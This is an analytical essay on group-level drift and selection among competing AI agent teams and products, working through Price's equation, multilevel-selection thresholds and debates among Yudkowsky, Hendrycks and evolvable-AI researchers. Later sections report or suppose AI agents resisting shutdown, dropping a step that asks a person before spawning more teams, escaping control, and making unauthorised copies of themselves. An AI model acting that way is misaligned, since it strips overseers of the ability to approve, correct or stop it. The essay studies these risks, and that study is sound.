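# Group-level drift and the effective number of competing AI collectives

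## Selection, chance and the number of competing groups

Group-level drift is change in the mix of groups in a population caused by chance differences in which groups survive or multiply. Biologists contrast it with group-level selection, in which groups survive or multiply at different rates because of traits they pass on. Both can leave one kind of group common and the rest gone. Drift is a more plausible explanation when there are few groups, because luck tends to average out over hundreds of groups but often does not over six.

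The distinction now matters for artificial intelligence because several companies sell products in which AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps) work together as a team. Suppose six such products compete, three organised one way and three another, and a few years later all the surviving products are organised the same way. That design may have worked better, or the companies behind the other design may have run short of money for unrelated reasons. Anyone predicting how the next products will be organised needs to know which happened, because selection would tend to favour the same design again and chance would not.

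### What an AI collective is

An AI collective is a set of AI agents that works, and succeeds or fails, as a unit. One example is an agent team in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The feature, which Osmani (2026) described in *Claude Code Swarms* on 5 February 2026, is still experimental. According to Anthropic's documentation, a lead session starts the other agents, gives them work and combines their results. Each teammate has its own working memory. The agents message one another and share a task list, where each task stays locked until any work it depends on is done.

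Such a team is short-lived, because the software deletes its configuration, which holds little more than identifiers, when the session ends. But the project's standing instructions remain for every new teammate to read, as do any roles, such as security reviewer, that a user has written down as reusable definitions. A later team that starts from the same files will resemble the earlier one, so teams have something like birth, death and inheritance. The word "collective" can also mean a whole multi-agent product, and there are far fewer products than teams.

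Evolution by selection at any level requires that units vary, that the variation affects how well they survive or reproduce, and that descendants inherit it, so births and deaths alone are not enough. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, applies these three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out, to whole species. Jablonski's example is the size of a species' geographic range. Species differ in range, widespread species survive better, and related species have more similar ranges than chance would produce.

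Agent teams can easily meet the first condition. In some teams the lead assigns every task, and in others teammates pick up the next open task themselves. If self-assigning teams finish more work, users may keep them and start more of them, which would meet the second condition. Teams may not meet the heredity condition. If every user designed a team from scratch, new teams would inherit nothing from successful ones. Jablonski makes a similar criticism of research on ants and other social insects, arguing that selection among colonies requires daughter colonies to inherit the parent colony's traits and that biologists have mostly neglected to check whether they do.

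Directional selection requires still more, since it has to keep moving a trait in the same direction over several generations. A generation of collectives is the time it takes for the number of replacements to equal the size of the population. If six products are on the market, one generation passes after six replacements, however many software updates the products receive in the meantime.

### Two ways of scoring a group

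Biologists use "multilevel selection" in two senses, which differ in what counts as a group's success. In the first, a group's success is the number of members it produces. Biologists still count individuals, and the group matters because belonging to a good one helps an individual reproduce. In the second, a group's success is the number of new groups it produces. Jablonski places older work on "group selection" mostly under the first sense and the study of species and larger lineages under the second.

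If an agent team does well and its operator responds by running many more copies of its agents, wherever they end up working, the team has succeeded in the first sense. If the operator or a rival company sets up new teams on the same pattern, the team has succeeded in the second. A team could do one without the other. For example, it might grow from five agents to five hundred without anyone using it as a model for new teams.

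Drift among groups matters most directly for the second kind, because there the groups are the population. Six collectives are a population of six, even if each contains a thousand agents. In the first kind, the agents are the population, and chance events that affect them one at a time largely cancel out. But some chance events affect a whole group at once, as when a company shuts down a product, so having few groups can matter there as well.

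### A lottery among six groups

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* explains drift with an urn of coloured balls. A blindfolded person who draws a large sample will get colours in nearly the same proportions as the urn, but a small sample may have quite different proportions. If the small draw is repeated each generation, the proportions change randomly over time. A lottery among groups shows the process better, because the urn does not include reproduction.

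In a hypothetical population of six collectives, a lead assigns tasks in three, and the agents choose their own tasks in the other three. The two designs are equally good. In each round, three collectives chosen at random survive, and each survivor is copied once, which brings the number back to six.

There are 20 possible sets of three survivors, all equally likely. In 18 of them, one design keeps two collectives and the other keeps one, so after copying the split is four to two. In the remaining two, all three survivors have the same design and the other disappears. An even split cannot recur, because the number of survivors is odd. From four to two, the next draw has a one in five chance of eliminating the rarer design and a one in five chance of making it the majority. Otherwise the numbers stay the same.

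Fixation, the point at which every group in the population descends from one type, takes five and a half rounds on average. Two rounds make one collective generation here, so the contest is typically over in less than three generations. There is an 18% chance that one design goes from half the population to two-thirds in the first round and to all of it in the second. An observer who saw only that would probably conclude that market competition had selected the better design.

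If the same lottery starts with 600 collectives, 300 of each design, and 300 survive, the typical shift in a design's share after one round (its standard deviation) is about 2 percentage points, compared with 22 points with six collectives. About 95% of the time, the share stays between 46% and 54%. The chance that a design vanishes in the first round is less than 1 in 10^178, and fixation takes roughly 800 rounds. Half of the collectives still die each round, but the share changes less because the good and bad luck of 300 collectives with the same design nearly cancels out.

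If someone reran the six-group lottery from the start, the other design would win half the time. This dependence on accidents of history is called contingency. Jablonski cites a remark that contingency plays the same role in selection among species as drift does in ordinary selection. Many groups of related species contain only a few species at any one time, and in classic computer simulations with about four species per group, chance often changed the group's make-up. Turnover also tends to be slower at higher levels, so there are fewer generations as well as fewer units. Biologists disagree about how much species drift mattered in the history of life. Jablonski notes that Simpson and Müller consider it a minor factor because sustained trends are scarce in the fossil record.

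The lottery is pure drift by construction. Real competition is likely to mix drift with selection, which makes both terms awkward to define. Suppose self-assigning teams are better but lose because two of their makers go bankrupt. The philosopher John Beatty argued that such improbable results make selection and drift hard to tell apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roberta Millstein responds by defining both by their causes. The process is selection if heritable differences affect reproductive success, even when the less fit happen to win, and drift if those differences are causally irrelevant. On this account, we cannot tell from a list of survivors alone whether they were selected or lucky, because that depends on how the outcome came about.

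### Price's equation and what it measures

George Price, who turned to evolutionary theory after working as a chemist and a science journalist, found a general way to write down how much of a change comes from differences in reproduction. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the value of some trait in each group, Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and w is relative fitness, the number of descendants a group leaves divided by the average for all groups. The first term on the right, the selection term, is the covariance between z and w. It is positive when groups with more of the trait tended to leave more descendants. The second term covers changes between parent and offspring, such as a new owner's alterations to a copied team. If copies are exact, the second term is zero and the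 change in the average trait equals the covariance. When only two types compete, it is simpler to compare them directly using r, the ratio of their rates of multiplication, where r = 1 means no difference.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the selection term from changes in each group's share of the population. If a group has share q and relative fitness w, its descendants make up a share qw of the next population, so its share changes by q(w − 1). Multiplying this change by the group's trait value z and summing over all groups gives the average of wz minus the average of z. This equals the covariance of w and z because relative fitness averages 1. The derivation holds for any kind of unit, and Frank explicitly allows the units to be groups.

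The lottery shows that the equation's "selection term" can come entirely from drawing lots. Self-assigning collectives have a trait value (z) of 1, and the others have a value of 0. If two self-assigning collectives and one other survive the first round, and each survivor leaves two collectives, counting itself, then the average number left is one. Relative fitness (w) is therefore 2 for survivors and 0 for the rest. The average of wz is 4/6 and the average of z is 1/2, which gives a covariance of 1/6. The equation is correct, since the share of self-assigning collectives also rises by exactly 1/6, from one half to two-thirds.

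Counting every group there is does not remove this problem. *The Generalized Price Equation* (Van Veelen, 2024) illustrates this with a population of two. One parent carries a gene and has two offspring, and the other lacks the gene and has none. The covariance is 1/2, and the regression slope suggests that the gene adds two offspring. Two parents are too few to make that estimate believable, even though they are the whole population. Van Veelen compares this to a genetic disorder so rare that only a handful of people in a country are born with it over several years. A doctor could have complete records of all of them and still be unable to give the next patient reliable odds of survival. Similarly, a complete list of six AI products shows what happened to those six but provides little evidence of what the design would do for a seventh.

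One remedy is to use a group's expected number of descendants instead of the number it actually left. Gardner shows that this removes chance from the selection term. Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, goes further and uses "selection" only for differences in expected descendants caused by differences in traits. In the lottery, every collective's expected number of descendants is one, so selection is zero whatever the draw. In practice, however, expected success cannot be observed directly in a market, and estimating it requires many groups, many repetitions or a good understanding of why groups fail.

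Rice also found that small numbers change the average outcome of selection as well as adding noise. In one of his examples, individuals of one type leave 0 or 1 descendants with equal probability, and those of the other leave 1 or 2. In a very large, evenly split population, the fitter type's share rises by 6/24 in one generation. With only one individual of each type, the average rise is 7/24, although single outcomes range from no gain to complete takeover. In small populations, selection also favours types whose reproductive success varies less, and this effect is inversely proportional to population size. Among six collectives, a steady design could therefore have an edge over an erratic one with the same average success.

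Even a large sample would not show that a trait causes differences in fitness. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, point out that a trait and fitness can vary together because something else affects both. For example, a rich company might be more likely to adopt self-assigning teams and also better able to keep a product alive. The covariance would then be real and repeatable, even though the way the agents share out tasks contributed nothing to it.

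### Selection inside groups and chance among them

Much of the biological debate about groups concerns a conflict between levels. Okasha and Otsuka show how Price's selection term splits when individuals live in groups of equal size:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + average of the covariances inside each group

On the left, w and z now describe individuals. W and Z are the average fitness and average trait value of each group's members, so this is multilevel selection of the first kind. Altruism is the standard case. Groups with more altruists do better, which makes the first term on the right positive, but altruists do worse than other members of their group, which makes the second term negative. An AI version might be an agent that spends much of its effort checking its teammates' work. Its team benefits, but an operator who selects agents by individual output would drop it. Frank (2011), in *Natural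 selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, adds that the more rounds of selection take place within groups for each round among them, the more selection within groups tends to dominate.

Selection among groups can be outweighed by selection inside them or by chance among them. People often confuse these two problems, but a population can have one without the other. In OpenAI's Multi-agent feature, for instance, all the agents in a team use the same model and have the same tools. If agents inside a collective do not differ in anything they pass on, there can be no selection inside it to oppose selection among collectives. Six such collectives would still drift, just as the six in the lottery do. With ten thousand collectives whose agents do differ, chance among them would be much weaker, but a trait that helped the team could still disappear because agents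 without it did better inside every team.

The two problems also need different remedies. Limiting competition among the agents in a team helps with the first problem but does not increase the number of teams. Group-level drift belongs to the second problem, where the outcome depends on how many collectives compete, how faithfully new ones copy the old, how many generations pass, and how much the design affects fitness.

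## The view that there are too few collectives and generations

Selection among today's AI collectives would act on very few groups, with little time for new groups to replace old ones. Some writers on evolution have argued that selection among groups achieves little under these conditions. Population biologists calculated how many groups are needed for a benefit to the group to outweigh a disadvantage to its members. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued that corporations undergo selection but do not evolve. None of them was writing about teams of AI agents, so their arguments could be right about animals and firms without applying to AI collectives.

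### Leigh's three conditions

The biologist Egbert Leigh (1983), in *When does the good of the group override the advantage of the individual?*, considered a species divided into N populations with n reproducing individuals in each. N, the plain count of competing groups, is the census number. The trait in question helps the population but puts the individuals who carry it at a disadvantage to their neighbours. Leigh concluded that selection among groups can override the individual's advantage only if three things are true:

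- The populations exchange no migrants.
- Each new population comes from a single parent population.
- There are more populations than effective individuals in each population. ("Effective" discounts individuals who leave few or no descendants.)

Migration and mixed founding weaken selection among groups because they reduce the differences between groups, and selection among groups can act only on those differences. If each new population takes half its founders from one randomly chosen population and half from another, its average trait is the mean of two independent draws, so the variance among new populations is half the variance among the old ones. After three generations, an eighth of the original variance is left, unless chance creates new differences. Mixing also puts selfish individuals back among altruists, where they do best.

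Whether AI collectives meet the condition on numbers depends on what counts as a group. Six products that each run thousands of agents are far too few, but a thousand separate teams of five agents are more than enough. The conditions on migration and founding look hard to meet in either case. A user can copy a good role definition from one team's files into another's, which amounts to migration. Founding is mixed when a developer building a new product borrows from several rivals at once.

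Some biologists don't accept that a little migration is so damaging. In the mathematical analysis in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012), even strongly self-sacrificing behaviour can spread from rarity at realistic group sizes and migration rates, provided that altruists help or withhold help depending on what the rest of the group does. For example, an agent might check its teammates' work only while enough of them did the same. Leigh's conditions are therefore most persuasive for agents that help unconditionally.

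### A model of groups that split

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, worked out how the number of groups affects the benefit that helping must bring. Their model has N groups (they write m) of up to n individuals, each either a helper or selfish. A helper gives up an amount c to produce a benefit b, which the other members of its group share. Selfish individuals give up nothing but still receive their share.

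At each step, one individual from the whole population reproduces, and individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen. The offspring normally stays in its parent's group. If the group is already full, then with a small probability q it splits into two daughter groups and a random group dies, which keeps the number of groups at N. Otherwise, a random member of the full group dies.

Selfish individuals reproduce faster than helpers in the same group, but groups with many helpers grow faster and are more likely to split before they die. For helping to spread from a single individual to everyone, the helper's descendants must take over their own group, even though they reproduce more slowly than its selfish members, and copies of that group must then replace all the others. Traulsen and Nowak assume that splits are very rare, so each group becomes all helpers or all selfish before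 the next split.

If helping made no difference to reproduction, a single helper's descendants would take over its group with probability 1/n, and that group's descendants would take over the population with probability 1/N. The overall chance would be 1/(nN). Traulsen and Nowak asked when a helper does better than this. For large groups and many of them, the answer is:

b/c > 1 + n/N

The result assumes weak selection, which means that payoffs change an individual's chance of reproducing only slightly. Under that assumption, a helper's chance of taking over its own group falls in proportion to b + c(n − 1). The benefit b counts against the helper here because it goes only to the helper's rivals inside the group. A group of helpers, on the other hand, gains an advantage over other groups in proportion to (b − c)(N − 1). Helping does better than a neutral trait if the gain exceeds the loss:

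(b − c)(N − 1) > b + c(n − 1)

Rearranging this gives b/c > 1 + n/(N − 2), the exact condition without migration. In *Group selection and kin selection*, Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) rederived Traulsen and Nowak's result from kin selection, the theory that explains helping by common descent. They confirmed that the exact form holds for any size and number of groups if selection is weak and splits and migration are rare. They also argued that Traulsen and Nowak were wrong to present group selection as a separate process from kin selection. The calculation is the same under either name, so this dispute does not affect how many groups are needed.

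Subtracting 2 from N matters much more with five groups than with 100. If each group has ten members, both forms give a threshold of about 1.1 with 100 groups, so a helper's contribution must be worth only about 10% more than its cost. With five groups, the simple form gives 3 and the exact form gives 4.33. A helper that produces four units of benefit at a cost of one therefore meets the simple condition but not the exact one. Its group's gain is 3 × 4 = 12, which is less than its own loss of 4 + 9 = 13. With 100 groups, the loss is still 13, but the gain is 3 × 99 = 297.

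Migration raises the threshold further. If an offspring moves to another group with probability λ, the exact condition becomes:

b/c > 1 + (n + Nλ/q) / (N − 2 − λ/(nq))

The table gives the smallest ratio of benefit to cost at which helping does better than a neutral trait in groups of ten. In the last column, λ equals q, so on average one offspring migrates for every group that splits.

| Number of groups (N) | Simple form, no migration | Exact form, no migration | Exact form, one migrant per split |
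|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.12 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 3.53 |
| 6 | 2.67 | 3.50 | 5.10 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.33 | 6.17 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 11.00 | 15.44 |
| 2 | 6.00 | no ratio is enough | no ratio is enough |

If a full group splits at one birth in a thousand, one migrant per split means that only one offspring in a thousand moves between groups. Even this little migration nearly doubles the threshold for 100 groups, and ten migrants per split would raise it to about 11. Having many groups therefore gives little protection if members move between them.

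In the model, Leigh's condition on numbers also looks less like a sharp boundary. If there are more groups than members per group, n/N is below 1, and the simple threshold is below 2. With fewer groups, helping can still spread, but only if its benefit is larger relative to its cost. Six groups of ten would need a benefit-to-cost ratio above 3.5, which some kinds of teamwork might well reach. For example, if one agent spends a minute checking a file and saves its teammates an hour of repairs, the ratio is 60.

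Passing the threshold, however, only means doing better than a neutral trait. In five groups of ten, a neutral trait that starts with one individual takes over 1 time in 50, so a helper just above the threshold would still disappear about 49 times in 50.

The assumption that splits are rare seems to matter less than one might expect. Lehmann and colleagues also studied a life cycle in which all adults reproduce and die together and every group divides in every generation. With many groups, they found nearly the same condition, b/c > 1 + n/N + M, where M is the average number of migrants in a group. An average of one migrant per group raises the threshold by 1. The assumption of weak selection is more doubtful for AI products. If one design works so badly that its makers withdraw it within months, selection is strong, and the figures in the table are no longer reliable.

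Traulsen and Nowak also assume that a new group is equally likely to replace any other group. In *The cancellation effect at the group level*, Akdeniz and van Veelen compared this with a model in which groups sit in a ring and a new group replaces one of its parent's neighbours or, occasionally, the parent itself. Neighbouring groups often have a recent common ancestor, so cooperative groups compete mostly with other cooperative groups, which are harder to beat. With more than three groups, cooperation always needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost when competition is local. The difference can be substantial at intermediate rates of migration, but it disappears as migration approaches zero. Something similar could happen among AI products if a coding product competes mainly with other coding products that have already copied its best features.

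### Teams whose members have no rival interests

Leigh's conditions and Traulsen and Nowak's threshold both concern members' traits that are altruistic in the standard biological sense. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) defines altruism as behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises another individual's.

When a team's agents are all copies of one model, as in OpenAI's Multi-agent feature, an agent may lose nothing by helping the others, because the operator starts the next team from the same model and files whichever agent did the extra work. In Lehmann and colleagues' analysis, selection within a group depends only on how an individual's behaviour affects its own fitness. If that effect is zero, the helper's handicap disappears from the calculation, along with the term that made large groups a problem. Any design that helps the team, however slightly, then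 does better than a neutral one, even with only two teams.

The conflict can return if operators select agents by individual output. For example, an operator might combine models from several companies into a team and keep replacing the model with the lowest score. A model that lowered its own score to help the team would then be more likely to be replaced, so the thresholds would be relevant again.

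For teams of identical agents, the argument that there are too few collectives has to rest on chance among groups. With only six groups, selection does little to help a slightly better design spread. In a simple model of groups replacing one another, a design with a 1% advantage that starts in one group takes over about 17.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a design with no advantage. The objection therefore holds when the advantage is too small for the number of groups, but a large enough advantage would answer it.

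Some cooperation lies between altruism that leaves the individual worse off and behaviour that has no downside at all. In *Stochasticity, Selection, and the Evolution of Cooperation in a Two-Level Moran Model*, McLoone, Fan and colleagues (2018) simulated the Snowdrift Game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a pile of snow. Each would rather leave the shovelling to the other, but shovelling alone is better than not getting home, so cooperating can be in a driver's interest if the other does nothing. An agent might face a similar choice when a shared test fails and none of the team's work can go ahead until someone repairs it.

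McLoone and colleagues simulated 25 groups with no migration between them, starting with 10% of members cooperating. They ran 500 simulations for each combination of group size and cost, each lasting about 20 generations of groups and 100 generations of individuals. Selection at both levels could produce much more cooperation than traditional models predict, and could make it universal. So 25 groups and 20 generations of groups can be enough for a large change when a trait is only sometimes costly.

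Group selection may not explain all of the cooperation, though. The traditional models that McLoone and colleagues used for comparison leave out both chance within groups and selection among them. They also found that chance within a single large group almost always leads to full cooperation eventually if the cost of cooperating is below about 80% of the benefit. Twenty generations of groups is also a long time for products. If a market of 25 products replaced five a year, twenty generations would take 100 years.

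### Yudkowsky on corporations

The shortage of generations is central to *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007). He was replying to Perry Metzger, who had argued that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves out how much selection pressure there is. In Price's equation, the change in a trait depends on its covariance with reproduction, so competition changes very little if the trait or reproduction hardly varies, or if the two are connected only briefly.

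Corporations compete, sometimes create new companies and sometimes die. Incompetent ones go bankrupt more often, so the companies we see are likely to be more competent than a random sample of all companies ever founded. Yudkowsky compares this to the night sky. Stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be visible, so selection affects which stars we see. But a long-lived star does not pass its longevity on to new stars, so there is no reason to expect stars to gradually acquire complicated machinery for burning longer.

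A corporation's spin-offs inherit something from it, but Yudkowsky thinks they inherit too little for the effects of selection to last. Much of a company's character comes from its leading people, and a chief executive cannot be duplicated when the company splits. If companies four generations apart hardly resemble each other, selection more than four generations ago has left almost no trace.

Imperfect copying strongly limits the total effect of selection. Suppose selection moves the average of some trait by one unit in every generation, and new companies keep only half of their parents' difference from the industry norm. The average difference is half a unit after one generation, three-quarters after two and seven-eighths after three. It never exceeds one unit, however long selection continues. If new companies kept 90% of the difference, the limit would be nine units. With perfect copying,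 there would be no limit of this kind.

DNA copies itself so accurately that its effects can accumulate over millions of generations. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and a second gene that depends on the first can then begin to spread. He estimates that corporations would be at most ten generations into their evolution even if they copied themselves perfectly. The comparison is a little misleading for small populations, where one type can take over much faster. If six groups replace one another one at a time, a design with no advantage takes about five generations on average to take over, in the cases where it does. But ten generations are too few for a small population to build a complex adaptation through a long series of small improvements, each depending on the last.

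Yudkowsky ends with a list of what cumulative selection needs:

- things that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a lasting correlation between the characteristics and reproduction
- accurate inheritance over many generations
- frequent births that replace a significant part of the population

All of this has to continue through many rounds. When it does, he argues, selection can produce complex adaptations.

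The requirement about births explains why Yudkowsky, too, counts generations by how much of the population is new. A large population does not help if nothing in it dies. Yudkowsky imagines self-copying machines that consume the whole Earth and then run out of material. There would be a huge number of them, but less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died.

Yudkowsky also compares how much information selection and design contribute. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and specifying a complex feature of a company may take hundreds. He attributes nearly all of those bits to the people who designed the feature. Selection through bankruptcy adds only a few, since a round that eliminates half of the competitors supplies about one bit. On this view, an elaborate way of dividing work among AI agents is mostly evidence of what its developers were thinking,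 and only slightly evidence of what the market rewarded.

Agent teams meet some items on the list better than corporations do. A company's culture is hard to copy, but a file of instructions can pass from one team to the next without error. One commenter on the post pointed out that companies also hand on documents and computer programs, as well as looser habits. Another cited the economist Eric Beinhocker's suggestion that the business plan evolves, not the company. A third doubted that people copy business plans accurately, because the same idea means different things to different people. A written team design is less prone to that problem, at least while the same model reads it.

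The lasting correlation is harder to achieve. Suppose teams with a separate reviewer do better this year because the current model makes careless mistakes. If next year's model makes fewer of them, the reviewer may only add expense, and selection will start to favour teams without one. Even if the design were copied perfectly, selection would have favoured it one year and opposed it the next. Short-lived teams could go through many generations between one model and the next, but products could not, so Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for products than for teams.

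### What a single round can do

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to the argument. He accepted that the listed conditions might be necessary for evolving complex structures but pointed out that selection can have important practical effects without producing anything complex.

Bostrom's example is a population of tiny self-copying machines, each with a circuit that eventually stops it from making more copies. A mutation in one machine disables the circuit in its offspring, which keep copying themselves after all the others have stopped, and their numbers grow exponentially. This takes only one step of selection. If anything, the mutant is simpler than its ancestors, since it has lost a working part. Bostrom adds a case from the economist Robin Hanson, in which some space colonists use up resources to spread as fast as possible. Even if these colonists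 were very rare at first, they would eventually dominate the frontier of settlement.

The objection succeeds against any claim that a few generations of selection cannot matter. Selection among AI collectives could also matter without producing any new mechanism. Suppose most agent teams stop and ask a person before starting further teams, but one design omits that step. If operators find that design more convenient and it multiplies much faster than the rest, it could become the usual one within a single generation. Yudkowsky's point about hundreds of bits would be irrelevant, because removing a check takes very few bits.

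But Bostrom's examples also have features that make chance unimportant. One type multiplies far faster than the other, and it has room to grow without first displacing a rival. Once a few hundred copies exist, separate accidents are very unlikely to destroy them all. A new design used by only one of six products is more easily lost, because its maker might run out of money before anyone copies it. A single round of selection is also limited to the variants that already exist. Six products offer at most six designs, and if all of them include the request for permission, selection cannot favour omitting it until someone builds a product without it.

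## The view that a few collectives can be enough

Other writers argue that competition among AI systems already acts as natural selection, or soon will. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, made an early case for this view in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competing companies and armed forces will hand more and more decisions to AI agents, and that the agents that spread most will tend to be selfish. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He writes mostly about single agents, so his argument has to be extended to cover teams.

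### Hendrycks on Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. They will vary because users adapt them to different jobs and set them different limits. One company might tell its agents not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one might tell them not to get caught breaking it. New agents will resemble earlier ones because developers copy code and modify previous versions. Even developers who train a model from scratch reuse architectures and data that worked before. Some agents will also spread faster than others, perhaps because they are more accurate or harder to switch off.

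He expects selection to be intense because companies that refuse to delegate work to AI will lose out to companies that do. He also expects it to be fast, because the number of generations matters rather than the number of years, and AIs that edit their own code could make thousands of changes an hour. This only partly answers Yudkowsky's argument about the shortage of generations, because edits to an existing product do not count as new product generations.

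Web browsers are one of Hendrycks's examples of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer lost users as more websites stopped working properly in it, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. The example fits the case for small numbers, since only a few browsers have ever had many users and one design still spread to its rivals. But Hendrycks also notes that Microsoft's monopoly gave Internet Explorer an advantage unrelated to its quality, and Microsoft changed its browser's design without being replaced by a new company.

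Hendrycks says little about how the number of competitors affects his argument. He thinks there will be many AI agents, because a single one is unlikely to become all-powerful overnight and because several can specialise and work in parallel. But he sets out the three conditions without giving a minimum population or discussing drift, so his reasoning there applies equally to six products and to six hundred. When he briefly discusses group selection, he considers whether it would make AIs kind to humans. He thinks it would not, because groups made up only of AIs would probably do better than mixed groups and would compete harder with outsiders.

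### Evolvable AI

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. In their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection. In what they call breeder scenarios, people control reproduction and decide what counts as success. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from open environments and human control weakens.

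Breeding already happens, and The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of the paper's examples. Researchers have used evolutionary methods to improve prompts for language models. In another project, AutoML-Zero, short programs evolved from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

The ecosystem scenarios draw on older experiments such as Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. In Tierra, self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set no goal for them. Parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from nearby programs. Hosts then evolved resistance, followed by new parasites that exploited the old ones. Tierra shows that selection does not need a human breeder. But it had many small programs that copied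 themselves constantly, and a market with six AI products has nothing comparable.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that AI systems could take up working parts from one another, as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other lineages. A language model can draw on huge libraries of public code and reason about which new functions would help it survive or spread. Developers can also merge models or pass on adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. An agent team might adopt in a day a checking routine that took another company a year to develop. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that teams of agents are starting to function as higher-level units, which brings their argument close to selection among AI collectives.

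They also expect some differences in success to be large. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape control. They compare this to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. However, bacterial populations are so large that a resistant mutant is likely to exist already, while a group of six products may not include one with a trait that helps it escape control.

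In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who also argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that uncontrolled evolution is further off than they suggest. They point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. But they accept that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, and they do not claim that uncontrolled evolution has begun.

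The abstract, the announcement and the reply do not mention population size, drift or how many competitors selection would need. Rana and Singh (2026) make a related criticism in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful but think regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds. One such threshold could be a minimum number of independent competitors.

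The omission matters less for the ecosystem scenario, because systems that copied themselves freely could soon number in the thousands. For today's products, the objection about small numbers still needs an answer. These writers' work suggests three answers, although they developed their arguments for other purposes.

### Large differences in success

We can infer from Hendrycks's prediction of intense competition that chance may not matter much, even among six groups, if one design does far better than its rivals. In the simple model of groups replacing one another, a design that starts in one of six groups and multiplies twice as fast as the others takes over about 51% of the time, compared with 17% for a design with no advantage.

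Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one's descendants receive. That amount is the AI's fitness, f. He starts from a standard biological result, Fisher's fundamental theorem. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, average fitness rises in each generation by:

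Var(f) / average of f

Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1 and the other half has a fitness of 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1. Average fitness rises by the variance divided by the average, which is 1/2, and the fitter half grows to three-quarters of the population. This formula doesn't include the number of competitors because it tracks only each type's share of the population and leaves out chance. It is therefore a good guide for 600 collectives but only a rough average for six, where one bankruptcy can change the result.

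A large advantage also has to last. Harris shows that long-run success depends on a geometric mean of fitness across generations. A design that quadruples in one generation and halves in the next has doubled after two generations, while one that grows by half each time has multiplied by 2.25, despite its lower average growth per generation. A new model could cause such a drop by removing the need for a particular way of organising agents.

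Fierce competition does not guarantee large differences between collectives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes selection pressures from competitive pressures, which can exist even when adaptation is impossible. If six companies competed hard for customers but sold AI teams organised in exactly the same way, there would be no selection on how teams are organised.

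Hammond and colleagues expect selection pressures on AI. Developers, consumers and regulators all influence which models people use, copy or ban, and software can change much faster than organisms. How quickly successful behaviour spreads, which they call the intensity of selection, is crucial for predicting the outcome. Researchers can measure it, but the result usually applies only to the population and field they studied, so a high figure for chatbots might not apply to agent teams. This part of Hammond and colleagues' analysis is also mainly about individual agents, and they separately discuss goals and abilities that emerge only in collectives.

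They expect many agents to run on a few similar models, which makes it harder to tell what customers are rewarding. If three of six products use the same model and that model improves, all three may gain customers regardless of how their teams are organised.

Imitation, which Hendrycks expects, also reduces differences. In the example of Fisher's theorem, if the less fit half copies the fitter half completely, everyone has a fitness of 3 and the variance is zero. The better design has spread, but selection can have no further effect until someone introduces a new design.

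### Exact copies and borrowed parts

Hendrycks thinks AIs will easily meet the condition on inheritance, because developers can copy information directly from one agent to the next. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's point that companies inherit too little for the effects of selection to last. But Hendrycks counts any similarity between successive agents as enough, however weak, and weak inheritance would allow selection to begin but limit its total effect.

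Rapid redesign could also weaken inheritance. Harris points out that an advanced AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. In his model, fitness can fall towards zero if each AI designs only a less fit successor. He proves that fitness will approach the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all just like it. A team comes close to meeting the condition on copies if its instructions sit unchanged in a file, but it may not if it rewrites them every day.

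Harris's model of biological mutation gives an idea of how much accurate copying is worth. Some designs work only if their details are almost exactly right, and others tolerate changes. Let ν be the squared size of a typical copying error divided by the squared width of the range in which a design works well. If d traits matter, the design's long-run growth rate is its best possible rate multiplied by:

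(2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

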